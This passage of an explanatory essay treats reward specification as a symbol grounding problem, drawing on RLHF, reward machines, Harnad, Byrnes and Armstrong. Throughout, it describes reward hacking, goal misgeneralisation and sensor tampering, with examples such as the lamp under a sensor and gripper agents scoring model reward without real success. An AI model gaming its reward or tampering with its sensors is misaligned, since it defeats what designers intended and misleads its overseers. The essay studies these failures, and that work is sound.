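# Reward Specification as a Symbol Grounding Problem

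## What a reward specifies and what the symbol grounding problem is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number, its reward. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about, and hopes that high numbers will go with doing the job well. Reward specification is the work of making that rule express the job. The symbol grounding problem, which comes from cognitive science, is the problem of explaining how symbols inside a machine can be about anything in the world when the machine handles them only by their shapes and people supply the interpretation. A reward is also a number inside a machine that people interpret. For example, the designer reads a 1 as "the task is done". Few authors have discussed the two problems together, and how deep the resemblance goes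 is disputed.

A thermostat is enough to show the difficulty. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces the field with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within 2° of the target, and 0 otherwise. Whoever installs it wants rather more than that. They want the people in the room to be comfortable, at a price they can afford, and they would not want the heater running all day in an empty house. The rule leaves all this out. Strictly speaking it leaves out the room as well, since "temperature" in the rule is the reading of a sensor on the wall, and a lamp under the sensor could earn the reward in a freezing house. (Lambert uses the example only to teach vocabulary; the lamp and the heating bill are additions.)

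These are two different problems. The designer cares about the bill but forgot to mention it. In the lamp example, the designer did mention the right thing, the temperature of the room, but the word in the program referred to something else.

### States, actions and expected return

In the standard formulation time runs in steps. At each step the learning system, or agent, finds its surroundings in some state s (here, the current temperature) and takes an action a (heater on or off). The surroundings then change according to their own physics, and the reward function returns a number, R(s,a). The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise its expected return:

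J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three steps in a row inside the right band give a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An untrained thermostat flips the heater roughly at random. Over many runs, the training algorithm makes the sequences that score better more likely, until the thermostat follows a policy such as "on below 70°, otherwise off".

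The formula gives a number for each state and action but not the designer's reason for choosing it. This does no harm in some domains. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. Van Roy explains that in chess everyone knows which states matter in themselves and which matter only as means. Chess is also easy for a reason that Van Roy does not give and that bears more directly on grounding. Checkmate is a fact about the arrangement of pieces under the rules, so a program that has the arrangement has everything that the word "won" refers to. Outside games, what the designer cares about is usually not in the program's inputs.

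Van Roy's contrasting case is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish was granted literally, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward without doing the intended task. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first check that its goal is the one they actually want.

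### Rewards learned from comparisons

Nobody can write down R for a tactful letter, so developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score or rank an outcome, and use its predictions as the reward. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

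A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, offers a typical comparison. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests acknowledging the delay politely and supplies a draft apology with a blank for the new deadline. The other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A person marks the first as better. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every reply a score r and sets

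P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from choice theory. Suppose a judge perceives each reply's true reward plus some random error. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives exactly the probability that a's perceived reward is higher than b's.

Suppose the reward model initially scores the polite reply 2 and the curt one 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the polite reply 73% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 for the polite reply and 1.31 for the curt one. Widening the gap to 3 raises the prediction to 95% and cuts the penalty for the polite choice to 0.05. Fitting the model consists of making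 small corrections like this over many thousands of pairs.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that no unique reward function fits the comparisons best unless someone fixes the score of a reference answer in advance. A score of 2 therefore does not measure an amount of anything. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

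This looseness of scale is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking. A gap in the data is harder to deal with. Zeng and colleagues comment that the winning reply reflects politeness and professionalism, and readers will agree. But the record that the reward model learns from contains only two strings of text and a mark showing which one won. Politeness is the intended concept, which is what the designer wants the reward to depend on. The winning reply is also longer and contains a ready-made draft. Features like these are correlates, which accompany the intended concept in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. A labelling chain connects the mark to politeness. It is the series of causes that runs from the reply, through a person's reading and judgement, to the recorded choice.

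The chain can also carry information that the formula leaves out. Van Roy recalls a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on rewards fitted to these comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people favoured clips of climbing because they expected the key to follow, but the model was fitted as if each choice depended only on the clip itself, so the top of the ladder became a goal in itself.

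In RLHF for language models, the fitted score replaces R(s,a). The state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire reply, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs correctly. Developers therefore now use both coded and learned rewards, often on the same model.

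### Harnad's problem and proposed remedy

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the grounding problem its best-known statement in 1990. Many researchers then held that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* begins by defining a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, together with explicit rules for combining them into strings and those strings into further strings. The rules are themselves made of tokens, and they depend only on the shapes of the tokens they combine, not on their meaning. Someone must also be able to assign meanings systematically across the whole system, so that its strings describe things.

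That last condition requires only that the symbols can be interpreted, not that the interpretation belongs to the system. Harnad argues that the symbols' meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in the heads of the people who use them, just as the words in a book mean something only because readers supply the meaning.

Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more characters, whose entries lead to more characters, and the search never reaches what any of them mean. Harnad calls this difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces this second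 task. Defenders of such models used to answer that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks this reply leaves the problem unsolved, because picking out the right objects is nearly all of what cognition has to do.

The proposed remedy builds symbols up from two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. They let a system judge how alike two inputs are without knowing what either of them is. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things they could be confused with, which lets a system identify a horse as a horse. Names attach to these categories and become symbols proper when the system combines them into descriptions. In Harnad's example, a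 person who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first meeting one, because the new word inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad suggests that the filter could be a neural network that receives icons together with feedback about their names and adjusts its weights until it sorts them correctly. Developers fit a reward model in a similar way, with "polite reply" in place of "horse", although Harnad does not discuss rewards. Harnad notes that such a network resolves the confusion only provisionally, among the alternatives it has met so far. For example, a network that had seen only horses and giraffes could sort them perfectly by neck length.

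Whether Harnad's problem applies to a reward depends on the kind of reward. A reward function written in code fits Harnad's definition of a symbol system well, because the line that compares "temp" with 70 works the same way whatever "temp" stands for. A reward model is a neural network, and Harnad holds that networks are not symbol systems, because their patterns do not combine and recombine according to a formal grammar. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models still face the same difficulty. These models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols, and the numbers seem no better connected to the world than symbols are. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not apply this argument to reward models, but it extends to them because a reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that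 outputs one score.

Harnad's first example of the problem is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and carrying out by hand every step of a program that answers Chinese questions as well as a native speaker would. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that a computer running the program understands none either. Harnad uses the same set-up to ask a narrower question. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle is concerned with understanding and targets every kind of artificial intelligence, including neural networks, whereas Harnad asks only how the internal symbols of a symbolic system could have meaning of their own, and expects the question to have an answer. The narrower question is the useful one for rewards, because a designer can leave open whether a reward model understands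 politeness and still need to know whether its score is about politeness.

### Five senses of grounding

Writers on language and AI use "grounding" in several senses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of them. The middle column below follows their definitions. The right column gives new examples about a household robot rewarded for a clean kitchen.

| Sense | What it connects | Example about a reward |
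|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | A state inside the reward model is about the actual cleanliness of the actual kitchen |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and the representations used in perceiving and acting | The state for "clean" has links to camera images of bare worktops and to the motor commands for wiping |
| Relational | A representation and other representations in the same network | The reward instructions tie "clean" to "no crumbs", "dishes put away" and "not dirty" |
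| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of an expression | The robot asks whether "clean" includes the inside of the oven, and the owner says yes |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of recorded knowledge | The program that computes the reward looks up "clean" in a database of hygiene rules |

All five kinds of grounding can be useful, and a robot with the last four would probably clean better than one without them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding escapes the circle of representations explained only by other representations. Each of the others connects one representation to another and leaves open what the second one is about. The hygiene database is more text. The camera image is another internal state, and if the camera is pointed at a photograph of a spotless kitchen, the robot can still link "clean" to the image even though the real kitchen is filthy.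 The conversation about the oven helps only if the owner's words, and the robot's, already refer to ovens.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that the referential sense of grounding is the relevant one. Harnad's remedy, a form of sensorimotor grounding, does less well by this standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it rests symbols on icons without explaining how, for example, a horse icon comes to be about horses. Harnad partly concedes this in the 1990 paper, where he accepts that an icon no more means the object it came from than the image in a camera does. He holds that meaning arrives with the complete system, once its symbols combine properly and it can identify and describe the things they refer to.

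### Why a correlation is not yet a representation

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like most philosophers who work on the question, hold that something can represent only what it can also misrepresent. A reward is therefore not about something merely because it rises and falls with it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it does not represent fire. If a smoke machine fills a theatre and an observer infers a fire, the error is the observer's. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast smoke with a group of nerve cells in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges. When these cells fire with no edge present, they misrepresent what is there, because their function is to detect edges.

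The thermostat's sensor raises the same issue. With a lamp beneath it, the sensor reads 70° when the room is 55°. The reading is accurate for the air around the sensor, and it is an error only if the sensor is supposed to measure the room's temperature.

It is harder to decide what a reward model's score is about, because the score correlates with many things at once. Suppose the model gives a high score to a long and insulting letter. The score is wrong if it is about politeness, right if it is about length, and may be right if it is about what hurried judges tend to approve. The correlations in the training data fit all of these descriptions. The designer will call the score a mistake, but the standard for that judgment is in the designer's head, which is the dependence on an interpreter that Harnad described.

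A theory of reference has to find the standard somewhere else. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the journal version of the paper, bases the standard on a history of selection that gives an internal state the function of carrying certain information. In a post written after publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory for artificial networks may differ from theories made for animals, but they say any theory must still separate content from mere correlation and explain how error is possible. They also raise the possibility that a network's states are about something that matches no human concept. A score could then be about something other than politeness or length that the designer has no word for.

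### Where the question arises

"The reward" can refer to several things, each of which could be grounded or ungrounded. One is the specification itself, the line of code or the written instruction. In the thermostat's program, "temp" refers to the room's temperature because the programmer meant it to and because the thermostat is wired to a sensor in that room. A written instruction such as "prefer the more polite reply" means something to anyone who reads English. Developers now give such instructions to AI systems that judge outputs in place of people, and an instruction's effect on the reward then depends on how the judging system interprets it.

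That moves the question to the internal states of the reward model. Nobody assigned meanings to these states. They were formed by training on comparisons, and experiments can partly settle whether they track the intended concept or a correlate. Some methods adjust the language model directly on the recorded preferences, without training a separate reward model, so any grounding has to be found in the trained language model.

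A trained agent's aims may also differ from what the reward specifies. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divide the work into learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, and learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. They see an advantage in being able to check the two separately. They also write that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. This is true of training, which pushes the policy towards higher reward, but the finished agent may not represent that reward, or aim at it once circumstances change. In new situations, it may competently pursue something that merely correlated with the rewarded goal during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

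The thermostat's reward function gives reward for temperatures from 68° to 72°, but the policy it learns is "on below 70°, otherwise off", which contains neither that range nor the reward. Harnad uses a thermostat with the same 70° threshold to illustrate Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one, since an ordinary thermostat doesn't explicitly represent its rule. A more capable agent may have a world model, a learned account of what exists and what causes what, and may use it to represent the outcome it works towards. That outcome could be a warm room or a sensor reading of 70°, and training rewards both equally if nobody ever puts a lamp under the sensor.

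## The view that reward specification inherits the grounding problem

A few writers conclude from cases like the lamp under the thermostat's sensor that anyone who specifies a reward faces Harnad's problem over again, with a number in place of a word. They mostly argue from examples. Spelled out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows (the wording and numbering are a reconstruction, since no author gives the argument in this form):

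1. The reward reaches the learning algorithm as a number, and the algorithm uses nothing about it except its size.
2. The number means "the task is done" only because the designer reads it that way.
3. Nothing in the number ties it to the intended concept. Any other feature of the world that would have produced the same numbers fits it equally well.
4. So if the trained system is to have an objective about the intended concept, the tie must come from somewhere other than the number.

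The algorithm uses only the size of the number, almost by definition. The claim that the number's meaning lies in the designer's reading applies Harnad's point about books to a number. The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, that nothing ties the number to the intended concept. This is true of the number taken by itself, but a number that arrives from a sensor is caused by something in the world, so some of the tie may already exist.

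The argument can support a strong conclusion or a weak one. The strong conclusion is that a system trained on such numbers has no objective about the world. It has only a tendency to make a number go up, and "keeping the room warm" is the designer's description of that tendency. This requires the further premise that neither the sensor, nor the agent's world model, nor the labelling chain connects the numbers to what they are supposed to represent. The weak conclusion is that the system may well have an objective about the world, but the rewards leave open which one. This requires no theory of meaning, only that two candidate objectives, such as keeping the room warm and keeping the sensor warm, would have earned the same rewards in every situation that came up in training.

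A designer who accepts the weak conclusion can try adding situations that separate the candidates, for example by occasionally putting a lamp under the sensor and withholding the reward. According to the strong conclusion, this would achieve nothing because it only adds more uninterpreted numbers.

A formal result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, supports the weak conclusion. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers the case where nobody knows how rational the person is. Someone who always picks the best action for a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst action for −R, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. According to a later commentary, *The Pointers Problem*, favouring the simpler explanation need not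 solve this, and a learner that considers only simple hypotheses can easily get the sign of the reward wrong. The result supports the argument only by analogy, because it concerns inferring a reward from behaviour rather than a trained system's objective from its reward.

### Tasks written in a formal language

The argument fits best where designers write the task in a formal language. Reward machines are a common choice. They suit tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent has already done, such as fetching coffee, where arriving at the office counts only if the agent went to the coffee machine first. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine by these parts:

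- a finite set of internal states, among them a starting state u₀, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure beyond repair
- a finite set of propositions, such as "coffee" and "office", each true or false at any step
- a transition rule, which takes the current internal state and the set of true propositions and returns the next internal state
- a reward rule, which assigns a number to each move from one internal state to another.

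The machine has no contact with the environment. That is the job of a separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), which takes the environment's state, the agent's action and the resulting state, and returns the propositions that now hold. Parac and colleagues trace the coffee task on a grid of 12 by 9 squares, with a coffee machine at (3,6) and the office at (4,4):

| Move | Agent's position | Labelling function returns | Internal state afterwards | Reward |
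|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4,6) | nothing | u₀ | – |
| left | (3,6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | nothing | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | nothing | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | office | accepting | 1 |

An agent that walked straight down to the office would receive no reward because the machine would still be in u₀. The machine's internal state records how much of the task the agent has completed.

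Everything to the right of the labelling column manipulates symbols by their shape. If a programmer renames "coffee" as "p1" in both the machine and the labelling function, nothing changes. This nearly matches Harnad's definition of a symbol system, and researchers in the field use the same vocabulary. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) states that the symbols "must be grounded in the environment to be meaningful" and gives that role to the labelling function. Researchers have therefore already taken the step from meaning to reward for reward machines.

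If the labelling function wrongly returns "coffee" at a water cooler, the agent learns to visit the cooler and then walk to the office, earning 1 on every trip without delivering any coffee. The reward machine still works correctly, since its rules require only that "coffee" come before "office".

Published experiments contain less obvious failures. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a grid in which a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite and has only a probability that each square contains gold. For one nearby square that actually contains pyrite, that probability is 0.6. A robot that counted any square above 0.5 as gold often dug there and went straight to the depot with nothing of value.

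Keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them led to a different mistake. After one dig in a square with a 0.3 probability of gold, the robot puts the chance that it has collected gold at 0.3. A standard update treats each further dig in the same square as new evidence, so the figure rises to 0.51 after the second dig and 0.97 after the tenth, following 1 − 0.7ᵏ for k digs. The chance should stay at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the square had gold. The robot dug in the same place repeatedly. In a simulated house, a cleaning agent with the same flaw often stayed in the foyer while its estimate that the kitchen was clean kept rising, although it had never entered the kitchen. Parac and colleagues show the same effect in the coffee task, where an agent that stands still goes from 65% to 96% confidence that it has been to the coffee machine.

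In the gold and kitchen experiments, the training rewards came from the true labels, so faulty labels corrupted only the agent's record of its progress. The best method predicted the machine's internal state from the whole history and nearly matched an agent with perfect labels. In the larger environments, it had learned from 2,000 episodes that came with the correct answers. The agents' mistakes can be identified because the simulator contains the truth about the gold and dishes, which designers working outside a simulator seldom have for their own tasks.

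The agent might instead try to recover the labelling from the rewards. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) train a network to match images to propositions, given the reward machine and the rewards but no image labels. Their agents learned better than standard agents that could not use the machine. But Umili and colleagues point out that several labellings may fit the same rewards when the designer intended only one. They call the unintended ones reasoning shortcuts, and show that no amount of data can rule out some of them, because they follow from the structure of the task.

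Their example task is to visit a pickaxe, a lava square and a door in any order. All six ways of assigning the three names to the three kinds of square produce the same rewards (the count of six is this report's own). The ambiguity is harmless for this task, since the agent visits all three anyway, but it becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network for the task "go to the door and avoid the lava". This is a precise form of the weak conclusion. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) extends the technique to agents that handle many tasks. Training on varied tasks should help, because a labelling then has to fit all of them at once.

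Even with perfect labels, the data may not determine what the task is. Parac and colleagues imagine an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. A learner seeking the smallest reward machine consistent with its records will drop coffee from the task, because every arrival at the office earned the reward. The shorter task correlates with the intended one in this building, but in a building with a second door to the office, an agent could complete the shorter task without getting coffee.

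### Learning the labels first

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns the labelling from human labels instead of from rewards. Li, Klassen and colleagues first train a classifier on recorded runs in which each step is labelled with the propositions that are true at that step. A user then writes a reward machine for a new task using the same propositions. As the agent practises the task, the classifier labels each step, and the reward machine computes the rewards from those labels. The agent receives no outside signal of success.

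One test environment was an 8-by-8 grid of coloured shapes, with 5,000 recorded runs of random moves. The other was a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. The researchers steered the gripper by hand for only 350 runs and never deliberately handled more than one box in a run. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same recordings to predict whole-task rewards directly. The scores below are averages over five training runs, computed with the true labels.

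| Task | Best recorded run | Labels learned first | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grid: red, blue, then green object, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Gripper: hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Gripper: pick up the red, blue, then green box | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gripper: find the green box, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

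The gripper learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this being done. Li, Klassen and colleagues added small rewards for progress towards each proposition, and without them the gripper scored zero on all three of its tasks. Agents trained on the whole-task reward model in the gripper environment showed reward hacking, earning high returns according to the model's predictions but none according to the true labels.

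The classifier's connection to the world still came from a labelling function that the researchers had written by hand for the simulator. That function labelled the recordings, and the classifier picked up whatever connection to red boxes the function had. The paper acknowledges that ambiguity in the propositions could still lead to reward hacking. The results therefore fit the claim that grounding must come from somewhere other than the reward. They also show that grounding can require little labelled data, since 350 labelled runs were enough for tasks that nobody had recorded.

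The newest systems are designed to work without hand-made labels. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from an English description, and a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, labels the camera images. This combination succeeded more often than existing methods that take rewards from vision-language models in all three environments tested. It also allows for labelling errors. If a drawer needs unlocking before it can open, for example, a false "drawer open" label cannot by itself complete the task. But estimating how often the labels are wrong still required comparing a sample with the true ones. Part of the grounding problem has also moved to the vision-language model, since there is still a question of what its own "drawer open" is about.

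### Fixed reward circuits and a learned world model

Someone chooses the propositions in a reward machine, but *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, revised 2025) starts from the brain, where nobody chose them. Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, describes the brain as a learner with two parts. The cortex and related areas learn a world model from scratch. Genes specify the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply rewards and innate reactions.

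Suppose that Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. Byrnes holds that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, so the remark should hurt. But "Rita thinks I'm stupid" exists only as a pattern of activity in the cortex, built from concepts learned within a lifetime. The genes cannot wire that pattern to the right circuit, because they contain nothing about Rita. To learn the connection, the brain needs a signal that marks when the circuit should have responded, and something has to compute that signal. Byrnes calls this a kind of symbol grounding problem. The symbols are the concepts in a huge, unlabelled world model, and the fixed circuitry has to identify the ones that matter.

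Harnad asks how symbols connect to the world, whereas Byrnes assumes that the concepts are about Rita and politics and asks how the reward gets connected to them. An AI developer who wanted to reward a system for thinking of honest plans, for example, would likewise have to find the concept "honest" among millions of unlabelled internal patterns.

Byrnes's simplest sketch of a solution concerns geese. Goslings follow a prominent object that they saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, nearly always their mother, though boots and boxes have worked too. Byrnes proposes that a crude image detector, fixed by the genes, responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those hours, each detection sends a training signal to a predictor attached to the world model, which learns to give a high output for whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the signals stop and the predictor stops changing.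 A fixed connection carries its output to the reward circuitry, which can now reward the gosling for being near that object and for planning to get near it.

The detector can be crude because it has to work for only three hours, in a place where the most prominent thing in sight is usually the mother. In different surroundings it can pick out the wrong object, as it did with the boots. A reward model is in a similar position (the comparison is not Byrnes's) because developers train it on a limited range of cases in which the correlates and the intended concept mostly agree, and then often freeze it.

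A reader's comment on the post points out that the world model keeps learning after the predictor has frozen, so the patterns the predictor responds to may come to represent something else. This problem is more serious for AI than for geese. Byrnes doubts there is a direct fix, because no independent source of truth remains once the window has closed. A predictor that retrained itself whenever it was 95% confident might keep track of the mother, or it might drift until it responded to noise.

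No crude detector could recognise an insult about politics, so for social feelings Byrnes relies on what he calls "transient empathetic simulations". Over a lifetime, a predictor learns to produce a cringe when the world model represents "my stomach is getting punched". The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with it, so seeing someone else get punched sends a weaker cringe signal down the same line. This echo gives the fixed circuitry a usable sign that another person is feeling something, which it can combine with other signals. A very simplified circuit for envy would give a negative reward when its owner is unhappy and the echo indicates that somebody else is happy. In Rita's case, the circuit would presumably respond to an echo of her low opinion, without ever having to locate the concept of stupidity.

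Byrnes points to two gaps. First, the circuitry must distinguish such an echo from other passing feelings, such as those that come with imagining the results of a plan. Second, because the onlooker isn't punched, ordinary training would treat the cringe as a false alarm and gradually remove it. Byrnes suggests addressing both with another predictor, trained to fire when the person is attending to another human, so that the circuitry can recognise the echo and withhold the correction.

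Byrnes makes clear that all this is conjecture, and part of his case for it is that he can think of no other way to build most social instincts. The argument that some solution exists is stronger. People do care what Rita thinks, so if their concepts are learned from scratch, some mechanism connects those concepts to their rewards. Byrnes grants that a critic could instead reject the assumption that the world model is learned from scratch.

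### Grounding as something to test

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) moves the question from inside the system to an observer who wants to use it. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. On its own, the encyclopaedia is close to useless. A short text in both Linear A and English would let readers decipher it and so gain far more information than the short text contains.

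Armstrong's explanation depends on how the encyclopaedia was written. Its writer had a map, g_A, from features of the world to terms in Linear A, and an English reader has another, g_B, from the same features to English words. The bilingual text supplies the combination g_B∘g_A⁻¹, which takes a Linear A term to its feature and then to the English word. Someone could invent a key that turned a random text of the same size into truths about the world, but the key would have to contain all those truths itself. A short key works for the encyclopaedia only because its writer and reader both connect their words to the same world.

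The post's test also applies to rewards, which the post does not discuss. If a designer needs only the key "a high score means a polite letter" to learn about politeness from a reward model's scores, the scores are grounded for that designer. As the key needs more exceptions, such as for long letters, letters that contain a draft, or judges in a hurry, more of the information comes from the key rather than the scores.

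Armstrong first defined perfect grounding, in which an observer's estimate of another agent's symbol always equals the observer's own best estimate of the feature it stands for. This is too strict. For example, if the symbol stands for the number of people in a room, the observer should trust the agent when the agent is in the room, but not when only the observer is there. Armstrong later settled on a looser standard, under which a symbol is grounded for an observer if it is reliable enough across a wide range of environments to serve as evidence about what it refers to.

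A meteorologist's judgment of a room's temperature meets this standard. A thermometer's reading usually agrees with that judgment but does not meet the standard, because it will be wrong about the room if someone puts the thermometer in the sun or the fridge. The meteorologist would notice this and move the thermometer or ignore it. The reading in the fridge is still good evidence about the air in the fridge, so Armstrong prefers to ask what a symbol is grounded as, and in what contexts.

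The standard is practical, but it concerns usefulness to an observer, and a symbol can be useful without being about the right thing. In Armstrong's own example, someone feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and read the temperature from it, even if the person has no such concept. In the same way, a reward model could pass the test for politeness with nothing inside it that is about politeness. That may be all a designer needs, until conditions change. (The post also forecast that text-trained models would level off near human ability for lack of grounding, which events have overtaken.)

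Armstrong applies the question directly to rewards, using the example of an AI trained on videos of happy humans. The training fits at least two objectives, making more humans happy and making more videos of happy humans. Yudkowsky's example of a system meant to produce strawberries raises the same difficulty. Armstrong suggests that the AI could keep both objectives and apply diminishing returns to each. It might then fill the universe with videos, but it would also make people happy.

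One reply is that two candidates are far too few. A detailed world model allows exponentially many, and the intended one would get a tiny share of the weight. A defender answered that the number of acceptable candidates also grows exponentially, since any objective whose fulfilment makes people happy will do. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty yes-or-no details distinguish the candidates, giving about a million equally likely ones. With logarithmic returns, the best plan gives each candidate a share of effort equal to its probability, so a single correct candidate would get about a millionth. If only three of the details affect whether people end up happy, one candidate in eight is acceptable and human happiness gets an eighth of the effort. If all twenty matter, the share is again about a millionth. The dispute therefore depends on how many details matter, and nobody in the exchange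 had a way to count them for a real system.

The candidates need not be equally likely, but *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues against relying on a good predictive model to favour the human ones. Human values appear only at a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and training for prediction alone pushes a model towards lower levels.

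Another approach is to separate the candidates by what causes the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* studies a toy version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by simple rules, with small patterns called gliders that travel across it. The aim is to use an explanation of why a certain observation occurs to identify the occasions when a glider caused it. The intended application is to distinguish observations caused by people really being safe from those caused by sensor tampering.

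### Where the analogy with Harnad strains

Reward machines fit Harnad's definition of a symbol system, but a bare reward, such as the 1 from the thermostat's program, does not, because it has no grammar and does not form sentences. It resembles a symbol only in that someone interprets it.

Harnad also requires more of grounding than most designers do. His *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, distinguishes direct grounding, through one's own experience, from indirect grounding, through words that describe the experience of others. In it he complains that they use "symbol grounding" in a different sense from his. He could make the same complaint about work on reward specification. Armstrong's reader already knows English, so learning from the encyclopaedia is a case of learning a second language, which Harnad called merely difficult. Byrnes assumes that the concepts already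 have their meaning. The classifier in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, which learns to sort sensor readings under names, comes closest to the remedy Harnad proposed in 1990.

The most important difference is that a learner with only the Chinese dictionary has no link from any character to the world, while the thermostat has several. Its reward depends on the sensor reading, which depends on the temperature of the air around the sensor, which usually depends on the temperature of the room. The problem is that the reward could be about too many things. An argument modelled on the dictionary therefore gives little support to the strong conclusion that such a system has no objective about the world. The weak conclusion still holds, and the pickaxe, the lava and the door are a small but exact example of it. But it doesn't depend on Harnad's argument, so some critics regard it as the ordinary difficulty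 of learning from limited data rather than a grounding problem.

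## The view that grounding needs a body or needs of one's own

A thermostat is connected to the room it heats by only one sensor and one switch. Many researchers think the symbols in such machines lack meaning because the machines have too little contact with the world. To give a machine meaningful symbols, some would build its concepts out of perceiving and acting. Others think that even a robot with excellent senses would lack something, because nothing is at stake for it. In their view, the state of the world matters only to a system that can fail to survive. Most of these writers discuss minds or robots rather than rewards, so the applications to rewards below extend their views, except where Silver, Sutton and Byrnes discuss rewards themselves.

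### Concepts built from perception and action

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine needs sensors and motors from the start, and that with them it can largely do without central symbols. His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting drink cans. One routine used a laser to find a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's routine monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

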